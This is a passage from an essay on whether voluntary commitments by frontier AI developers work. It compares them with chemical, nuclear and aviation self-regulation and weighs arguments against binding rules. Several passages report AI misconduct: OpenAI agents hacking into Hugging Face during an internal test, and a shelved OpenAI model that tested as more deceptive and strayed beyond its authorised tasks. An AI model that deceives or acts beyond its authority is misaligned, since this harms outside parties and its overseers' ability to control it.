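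The answers are what one would expect given the companies' incentives. Every signer had published what its models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the AI Safety Institute test their models.

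The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent, while the other signers averaged about 40 percent. This is mildly good news, since the group includes most of the American companies whose models matter most for catastrophic risk. But large developers also publish far more documents for researchers to find, which may explain part of the gap.

None of these scores measures how much the pledge changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models before July 2023 earned the same point as one that started because of its promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that signers should report after six months on what they have done for each commitment, and in particular on what they would not otherwise have done. Reporting would take little effort, and the record is still so unclear mainly because the 2023 pledge did not require it.

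### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by a set deadline, so anyone could check whether they had. Twelve published one. Six others, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu, still had not when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Those six broke their promise and appear to have faced no penalty.

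Stelling and colleagues, who did the work at the research organisation SaferAI, then asked how much the twelve published frameworks actually commit their companies to. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight:

- how a company identifies risks
- how it analyses them and decides how much is acceptable
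- what it does to reduce them
- who inside the company makes the decisions and who checks them

Each framework received a score from zero to 100 percent on each criterion, with zero meaning that it did not mention the subject. Wording such as "we will" earned a higher score than "we may consider". One researcher scored each part first, and two others reviewed all the scores.

Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. Both scored higher on how they organise decisions, Anthropic with 49 percent and OpenAI with 35. The median for all twelve companies was 18 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8.

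These figures measure how closely Anthropic's written policy matched an ideal that older industries took decades to develop, and that the researchers call aspirational. They don't mean that Anthropic kept a third of its promises. A more useful comparison is with what other AI companies have already agreed to do. A developer that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so immature science can't explain a good part of the shortfall.

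The table sets these scores beside those for the 2023 pledge, for companies that appear in both studies.

| Company | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 pledge | Strength of the safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (for frameworks, Google DeepMind) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
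| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The order is similar in both columns, but the scores differ widely because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked for any adequate sign that a company had met a fairly modest commitment, while Stelling and colleagues looked for a detailed and firm plan for dealing with catastrophic risk. Someone could therefore make the industry look good or bad by citing only one column.

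Rankings also depend on what the scorers count. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, but another group, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues counted only the text of the framework, whereas AI Lab Watch looked at broader evidence of safety work. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this, but it is a reason to treat G42's score with some caution.

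The most important finding is that all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. The Seoul signers had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but outsiders mostly can't do that with wording like this. Several companies also judge their risks relative to their competitors' models, so if one developer lowers its standards, the others can follow without departing from their policies.

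Scores based on documents can underrate a careful company that writes little and overrate a careless one with skilled policy writers. Stelling and colleagues, for example, could check whether a company had promised an outside audit, but not whether the auditor was any good.

Public documents are more useful for showing when a company has contradicted itself. In a draft framework, xAI set specific limits for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded those limits. The final framework, published in August, left them out. xAI had also promised to share its test results, but it released Grok 4 without the customary document describing them. This shows that a limit does little to constrain a company that can remove it, though it doesn't prove that xAI removed the limits because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

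### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 matters more than xAI's because Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework and had made an unusually definite promise. It first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, where other companies were asked for something similar.

The old policy was a set of if-then rules. Anthropic named abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as the ability to substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. For each ability, it specified the safeguards required against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. If a model gained one of these abilities before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would restrict or withdraw the model, and would stop training more capable ones until the safeguards were in place.

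An escape clause allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor had passed such a threshold, or was about to, without comparable safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that another dangerous model would then add little to the overall risk. If it did lower its requirements, it would publicly acknowledge how large that risk had become and press the US government to regulate.

So Anthropic's old promise to pause was always conditional. The clause let the company continue when pausing would be hardest, in a close race against a less careful company. But Anthropic would have had to invoke the clause openly on a particular occasion and admit that the danger was serious, which would have given the public and the government a clear warning.

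According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a developer that paused alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. The argument has some force, but Anthropic knew about this problem when it made the promise in 2023, and the escape clause already dealt with it. The situation had changed by 2026 because dangerous thresholds were closer and governments had not imposed the common rules that would have made a pause easier.

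A second reason is that a rule requiring a company to pause if its model is dangerous gives the company a strong incentive not to conclude that it is. The evidence is often ambiguous enough to allow this. For instance, tests might show that a model can answer difficult questions about pathogens, but not whether it could guide a beginner through the laboratory work. If concluding that the model is dangerous would stop the company's main business, its staff will feel pressure to ask for more testing.

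Anthropic sometimes resisted such pressure. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. But those safeguards were ready, so the decision did not require a pause. The same decision would have been much harder if they had not yet existed.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company has replaced its general promise to pause with a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. Outside experts review some of these reports. Anthropic still foresees delaying development, but only if it believes that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

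Anthropic's new policy may well produce more honest reports, since admitting to a risk no longer triggers a halt automatically. But it also removes the one point at which outsiders could have insisted that the company stop, which was when a model crossed a stated limit. Anthropic can now accurately describe a growing danger in one report after another and carry on. The remaining condition for a halt is also easy to avoid, because a company in a close race can nearly always argue that a competitor is equally advanced.

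The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. They allow a company to revise its approach if it explains why, and Anthropic did explain. But signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's thresholds, and that promise has no exception for a company with reckless rivals.

Critics raised the decision again as Anthropic prepared to go public. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the dropped promise as part of their case. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people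 who want AI development to go faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than a thousand signatures within a week.

The argument Anthropic made in February is also its best answer to the charge of hypocrisy. If a pause works only when everyone joins in, a company can keep going while asking for common limits without contradicting itself, and Amodei did call for an industry-wide slowdown that autumn. But the company also has a financial interest in continuing. Basu, citing Reuters, writes that its share prospectus set out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An outsider can't tell how much of the decision came from strategy and how much from commercial pressure. The long list of signatures doesn't help either, since it shows only how many people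 distrust the company.

Anthropic's promise to stop lasted less than three years, even though the company's leaders took the danger unusually seriously. Anthropic changed the promise openly and gave reasons, which is better than quietly ignoring it, but the result was much the same for anyone relying on the promise.

### Restraint without a law

Companies have also held back models when no law required it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September for safety reasons, as Keith notes. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble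 staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

OpenAI gave up a planned release in a very competitive market after its flagship model failed an internal standard. This is evidence in favour of voluntary rules, because a company whose safety process was only for show would have found a way to pass the model.

When OpenAI made this decision, it was still dealing with the Hugging Face incident, and the FTC's investigation had been under way for months, although the agency had not yet confirmed it. Basu recounts a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI therefore had strong reasons to avoid another accident, whatever its written standards. The decision shows that the company can hold back a model when the public and the authorities are watching closely, but it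 is weaker evidence of what the company would do under less scrutiny.

OpenAI also lost little. It went without a new flagship for only weeks, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. Outsiders could not see the tests that GPT-6.1 failed and had to rely largely on OpenAI's word that the later model deserved to pass.

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 came before most of that summer's scandals, so fear of regulators explains less of the decision. The release also came only weeks after the company dropped its promise to pause, which is evidence against the view that Anthropic dropped the promise because it no longer cared about safety. A company can evidently act more carefully in a particular case than its formal commitments require.

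But Mythos was a relatively easy model to hold back. The danger from hacking was concrete, and Anthropic could demonstrate it with the flaws the model had found. Many of the potential victims were large technology companies that could use the model to fix their own products. A limited release helped these companies and brought Anthropic good publicity, while Anthropic went on developing later versions. A company would have fewer such incentives to hold back a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, or one that deceives its developers in ways they only partly understand.

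Both decisions were about release, and neither company stopped training more capable models or using them internally. Keeping a promise about releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which began in an internal test.

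## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Chemical companies, nuclear operators and aircraft makers began policing parts of their own safety decades ago, so researchers have had time to measure the results, which differ widely. A chemical industry code did little or nothing to cut its members' pollution. Nuclear operators built an inspection system that they and their regulator credit with making plants much safer. Boeing's own staff helped certify an airliner model that crashed twice in five months.

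### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. By 1990, 14 percent of the American public viewed the industry favourably, down from 30 percent in 1980. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

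The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the US chemical industry's main trade body, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress every year, and the association never expelled one for falling short. AI developers' safety frameworks rely on self-grading in much the same way.

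Such a code might still work through peer pressure and shared know-how. But a company could also join for the reputation without doing the work. Outsiders would then find it harder to identify careless companies, because every member could cite the same code.

King and Lenox tested this with the emissions reports that federal law requires from chemical plants. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care, and the others were the comparison group.

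Members polluted more than comparable non-members at the start. After the programme began, non-members sped up their yearly reductions by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2. King and Lenox don't conclude that joining made companies worse, because part of the gap lost statistical significance when they controlled for lasting differences between companies, and because members may have reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox are more confident that joining did not make companies better.

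The industry as a whole nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the period. A spokesman could have cited this real improvement as proof that the code worked, and only the comparison with non-members shows otherwise. Studies of AI companies' pledges have no such comparison group.

Later research found that the programme may have reduced accidents but not pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants polluted 15.9 percent more than equivalent plants outside the programme. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

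This is probably because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while its emissions mostly harm other people. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, similarly suggest that plants follow safety rules out of self-interest. This fits the theory that companies neglect harm to outsiders.

### What outside certification added

Campaigners showed the weakness of self-grading in 1992, when they phoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required members to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58 percent of the plants responded, and that only 17 percent of those answered every question. The association added reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

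From 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, made members hire independent auditors, who visited headquarters and plants. Members had to renew their certificates every three years. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King welcomed the reforms and thought early research showed a benefit.

Later studies that compared members with non-members before and after third-party certification began did not find a benefit from it. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) detected no effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small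 benefit, but probably not a large one.

One reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but no standard required a particular level of emissions (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013, a draft of the emissions study). Another is that government rules grew to cover more of the programme's original activities, from 13 percent in 1988 to 75 percent in 2002, which left less for the code to add.

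Like the reformed Responsible Care, the White House Accord relies on management controls and outside audits. The chemical industry's experience suggests that these audits will change little if they only confirm that a company has the right committees and procedures.

### The nuclear operators' inspectors

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. The commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes an institution that differed from Responsible Care in almost every respect.

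INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other operators for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched crews in simulator exercises and examined both the equipment and how people behaved. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to just tick boxes. It paid its specialists industry salaries, which government agencies often can't do.

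The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each nuclear plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. About 40 percent of plants got a 1. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

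A bad grade also cost operators money, because their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could see the grades and charged well-run plants less. An operator that left INPO would have had to arrange equivalent oversight or risk losing its insurance, and none had ever left. The policies covered damage to the operator's own site and the cost of interruptions, so the insurer gave companies a reason to protect their own expensive assets. A frontier AI developer whose model harmed outsiders might not lose a comparable asset.

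The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO's success depended on both peer pressure and federal authority. Some executives think that penalties had little to do with it, and Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits chief executives' involvement and harsh but private peer reviews rather than federal authority or fines. At Peach Bottom, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems in December 1984, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the company's response did not satisfy it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down. When the company proposed a plan for restarting, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

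Peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom until the NRC used a power that INPO lacked. INPO rarely needed that help. By 2000, it had given the NRC its assessment of a plant only twice, according to King and Lenox. But every operator knew it could do so, and Joseph Rees, the leading historian of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

INPO also stays out of politics. Its former head, Jim Ellis, said in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* that it legally cannot advocate for nuclear power. In offshore drilling, by contrast, the American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards and also lobbied for the industry. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards, which federal regulators had been copying into law, had sunk to the "lowest common denominator".

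The evidence that INPO made plants safer is good but not conclusive. American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in 1980 and more than 90 percent by the late 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns and no accident like Three Mile Island. But every operator joined INPO, so researchers have no comparison group, and federal regulation tightened over the same years. Operators also had an unusually strong financial incentive to improve safety. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive who puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million.

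That article also describes a system under strain. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, many of them startups, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. The NRC also plans to inspect plants less often, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, justifies partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Even if he is right, the Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO's inspections would have less influence if the regulator backing them were weaker.

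### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Some AI executives propose aviation as a model for AI rules, and its safety record is impressive. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although airlines flew at least ten times as much. Aircraft makers helped government inspectors achieve this. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of the makers' employees approve technical data on its behalf, because the makers have more engineers who understand a new design. In 2011 the oil spill commission praised this arrangement as a good way for industry and government to share experts.

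The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the planes crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in all, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

After an 18-month investigation, Democratic majority staff on the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had not classified MCAS as a safety-critical system. Good Morning America reported that this helped the company avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737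 Max Debacle* reports that Boeing withheld the result from the FAA, though Business Jet Traveler notes that no rule required the company to share it.

The FAA's system of delegating oversight to Boeing employees failed even though some people in it understood the dangers. They had little power to act, and the people who could act had reasons to side with Boeing. In 2016, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them on to the agency. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), FAA specialists also objected to some of Boeing's choices, but their managers overruled them at Boeing's request.

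Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, replied that the certification system was not broken, although it could improve. He had a point, since accident rates had fallen for decades with delegation in place. But the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said that the plane had been "compliant and not safe", which is a clear description of paper compliance. Fear of the consequences did not prevent it either. The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars and led to the grounding of its best-selling jet (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

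For AI, the most worrying part is that Boeing's own classification of MCAS affected how closely the FAA examined it. A frontier developer has similar power when it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold. An AI regulator with few specialists would probably have to delegate some testing to developers, as the FAA did. It would then need to require developers to hand over unfavourable results, and to give their testers a way to report to it directly without risking their careers.

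### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

The table compares the three cases on the conditions that seem to separate success from failure.

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | Boeing's delegated certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | 130 to 160 members, about 1,500 companies in the industry | 26 operators | One manufacturer |
| Shared fate | Strong for reputation, weak for pollution itself | Strong | Weak, as Boeing bore much of the loss |
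| Inspectors who know the work | Members graded themselves, with limited peer reviews from 1996 | Yes, from INPO and other operators | Yes, but Boeing employed them |
| Real penalties | No expulsions | Grades, premiums and sometimes jobs | Large, but only after the crashes |
| Public authority able to step in | Not tied to the code | The NRC could close a plant | The FAA could refuse approval, but its managers deferred to Boeing |

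Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most, but offshore drilling provides some evidence for the last condition. Between 2004 and 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission attributed the gap to differences in safety culture and regulatory systems, not to the nature of the work.

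Frontier AI has few companies, but INPO's small membership helped partly because its members hardly competed. King and Lenox note that regulation limited the rivalry between them, so an operator lost little by helping another to improve. An engineer on loan from Google to inspect Anthropic would see research that would be valuable to Google. INPO's peer inspections therefore probably can't be copied directly, and independent specialists would have to do most of the inspecting. The industry can afford them. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic was earning $65 billion a year at its August 2026 pace. INPO's whole budget for 2010 was $99 million, which is less than Anthropic was earning in a day.

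It is less clear whether AI companies share a common fate, since the Hugging Face incident was far too small to test this. King and Lenox also warn that companies that mainly fear for their reputation can protect it by changing what people think instead of what they do. Amodei seems aware of the temptation, since he wrote in August that AI companies could not regain the public's trust with "a glitzy marketing campaign".

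Expert inspection has only just begun, and under the Accord, companies choose and pay their own auditors. Boeing's case shows why inspectors need to be independent of the company they inspect as well as understand its work.

Penalties for frontier AI developers are weaker still. These developers have no equivalent of the nuclear operators' insurer, and Trout thinks one is unlikely to emerge without legal pressure. A developer that merely does its safety work badly might be fined in California, but it faces no grade from fellow chief executives and no higher insurance premium.

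Public authorities have only some of the powers they would need to step in at a frontier AI company. When Peach Bottom's managers failed to fix their plant, the NRC closed it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI chose to pause parts of its training for two weeks, and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer. The June export directive on Anthropic's models showed that the US government can act quickly, but an export restriction controls who may use a model. It doesn't let officials inspect how a company trains its models or stop an unsafe internal experiment.

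David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects that a regulatory agency would leave models waiting in long queues for approval. The nuclear system offers a partial answer, because INPO does much of the closest inspection and the NRC doesn't have to repeat all of it. A similar arrangement could save an AI agency a lot of work, provided it kept enough of its own experts to notice when the industry's inspectors were wrong.

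## What is the case for staying with voluntary rules?

Sacks's complaint about queues is part of a wider case against binding rules, and the people who make it want different things. Trump's White House would mostly let companies police themselves. Sacks left his White House post in March 2026 but still chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying that fear of AI is "becoming a panic". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favors public pledges that the FTC can enforce. The physicist Steven Koonin, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, opposes government approval of models but would legally require developers to open their safety records to a public body. Some of the best arguments against regulation therefore apply to licensing but not to lighter binding rules.

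### What a regulator can't know in advance

If Congress had written a safety test into law in 2023, the test would probably have covered a chatbot's answers to dangerous questions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face three years later might have passed it. Their developer would have been certified, and its safety staff would have spent their time on chatbot answers instead of the risks from agents.

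Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that any test required before release would work well, because the risks are so broad, people put models to so many uses and the technology changes so fast. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026) that new generations of models now arrive weeks apart. A regulator that took a year to write a test would be many models behind. (Robinson himself wants "hard law".)

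Even a technical definition can go out of date. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that covers only developers training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The bill might not cover a developer that built an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power.

Cato argues that a voluntary pledge avoids the rigidity of a statute. Under the White House Accord, each developer picks its own auditor, who needs no government licence and can ask new questions about each new model. Cato expects such audits to find weak procedures before anyone gets hurt.

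Colorado's experience gives the objection some support. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a milder one based on notices, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC complained that the rewrite removed many safety and testing requirements. Critics of early rules can call the first law a mistake, but Colorado changed it in only two years, so early rules aren't necessarily permanent.

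The best reply is that regulators know so little partly because the system is voluntary. An agency that sees only what developers choose to show it will still know too little in five years. Koonin's own remedy is to require developers to keep detailed records of what their models can do, how they failed under attack, what the safety tests found and which incidents occurred. A designated public body could read these records in confidence. He also sees merit in letting it require fixes, as a bank examiner can. He admits such duties can turn into "compliance theater", but still prefers them to relying on goodwill. The knowledge objection is a good reason to require disclosure, and to keep specific tests out of a statute, where only a legislature can change them.

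### The cost of waiting

Sacks points out that aircraft and drug regulators take years to review a new product, and predicts in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) that China would win if AI models had to wait that long. Koonin adds that AI is already helping to find drugs, read medical scans and forecast the weather. Someone who dies because a useful medical model came a year late is as much a victim as someone harmed by a dangerous model, though nobody will be able to identify them.

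The White House postponed signing the June order on model reviews over fears for American competitiveness, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The final version cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30.

The one recent delay with clear dates was even shorter. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July. Twelve days is a minor delay, though a formal approval process with lawyers and appeals would probably take longer.

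Whether queues form depends mostly on staffing. Suppose five developers each submit a model every 60 days, and each review takes one team 30 days. The agency receives about 30 models a year, but one team can finish only 12, so the backlog grows by 18 a year. Three teams could finish 36, so no backlog would build up, though each model would still wait 30 days for its review. Sacks is right if the agency is understaffed, as government agencies often are.

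Kahn, the Fortune editor who reported Sacks's "DMV for AI" remark, answers that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite the many rules they must follow. This shows that an industry can thrive under regulation, but a restaurant doesn't wait a month for permission to serve each new dish. A better answer is that people can use the waiting time, as Anthropic's partners did when they fixed software flaws while Mythos Preview was unavailable to everyone else. And many binding rules, such as a duty to report incidents, don't make anyone wait.

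As an alternative to prior approval, Sacks points to product liability and market pressure, which he says already discipline developers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. From 9 December 2026 the European Union will apply strict liability to software sold on its own, so an injured person won't have to prove the maker was careless. Lawsuits don't delay a release, so this approach meets the objection about waiting. But the White House cautioned Congress in March against "open-ended liability", according to Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. If Congress both rejects prior approval and limits lawsuits, little legal pressure on developers will remain. Liability also can't deter the largest disasters, because no company could pay for them. *Postpone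 the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, makes this the main argument for licensing.

Sacks also told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down, but should stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He has a point that competitors who agree to hold back products often harm their customers. But without such an agreement or a common rule, each developer has to slow down alone, and in Gan's model its rivals would only partly follow.

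### Rivals abroad

American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, and Sacks estimates that the United States leads China by only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

Koonin, who makes the most careful version of this argument, calls rules that slow only the West "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". Nuclear inspectors can look for reactors, enrichment plants and uranium, but model weights are files that anyone can copy in seconds. From outside, a data centre that trains an AI model looks much like one that forecasts the weather. States also tend to break agreements when keeping them would mean giving up a lot, and AI brings military power as well as wealth. Democracies would comply openly while nobody could check on authoritarian states.

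He overstates how easily a frontier model can be hidden. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters (learned numbers) trained on rented computers, which he says takes only a credit card and a cloud account. That may be enough for a capable model, but a leading system costs far more to develop and needs many specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. But his argument gets stronger with time, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling.

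A national rule can reach foreign developers through sales, chips and data centres. A government can require any company, domestic or foreign, to meet a safety standard before selling a model in its market. That works well for paid services but badly for published weights, which people can download from anywhere. A government can also inspect data centres on its own soil, whoever rents them. Koonin warns that developers could move abroad in response, but that would be hard for the biggest ones. The Common Dreams piece cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it.

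Control over chip exports is the most direct leverage the United States has over Chinese developers, but it has used it inconsistently. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres in other countries, a loophole that the department did not address until 16 November. If the government thinks China is too close behind for the United States to adopt safety rules at home, it is odd for it to approve these sales.

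If Sacks's estimate of the lead is right, the United States could accept a limited delay and still stay ahead. Suppose the lead is six months and a law delays every American release by one month. The lead in public products would fall to five months and stay there, because every release would be delayed by the same amount. The lead in what developers have built internally needn't shrink, since their researchers could keep working during the review. Halting training would reduce the lead much more. A six-month halt could eliminate it, unless Chinese developers depend so much on copying American work that they would slow down too.

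A six-month lead also limits what an American safeguard can achieve. If a Chinese developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model six months later, attackers can use that model instead, so the safeguard gives defenders only six months to prepare. This supports Koonin's advice to spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure.

Still, a rule that binds only American companies would deal with much of the danger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and no Chinese developer was involved. As long as the most capable models are American, a new kind of accident will probably happen first in an American company.

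### What governments could do together

Koonin thinks a broad treaty is futile but sees room for narrow ones. States might agree to ban AI systems that design biological or chemical weapons, attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons, and lethal weapons that no human meaningfully controls. He models them on the screening of DNA orders, where companies that make DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and few honest customers lose anything. Narrow treaties could reduce some of the worst misuse, but would do little about a developer losing control of its own model.

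At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that they could start with common safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wants countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

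Sharing incident reports is the easiest part of this, because it takes few resources and doesn't slow anyone down. The rest requires the participation of the United States and China, and neither government signed the Paris Call two weeks earlier, even though it was non-binding. Most of the requests in the Barbados summit's closing document were for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that could start without either superpower. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the members of the EU would open their combined markets only to developers that accept pre-deployment testing and independent audits. These countries could prepare a common position for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

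A developer might well accept an audit to keep customers in all those countries. But the threat works only if the governments would go without the best models. Kahn reports that after the June export directive, Britain began studying the economic damage from losing access to American models, which suggests that governments depend on the developers too. One country acting alone would probably give in before a developer did. A large group could hold out longer if its members stayed together.

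### One rule or fifty

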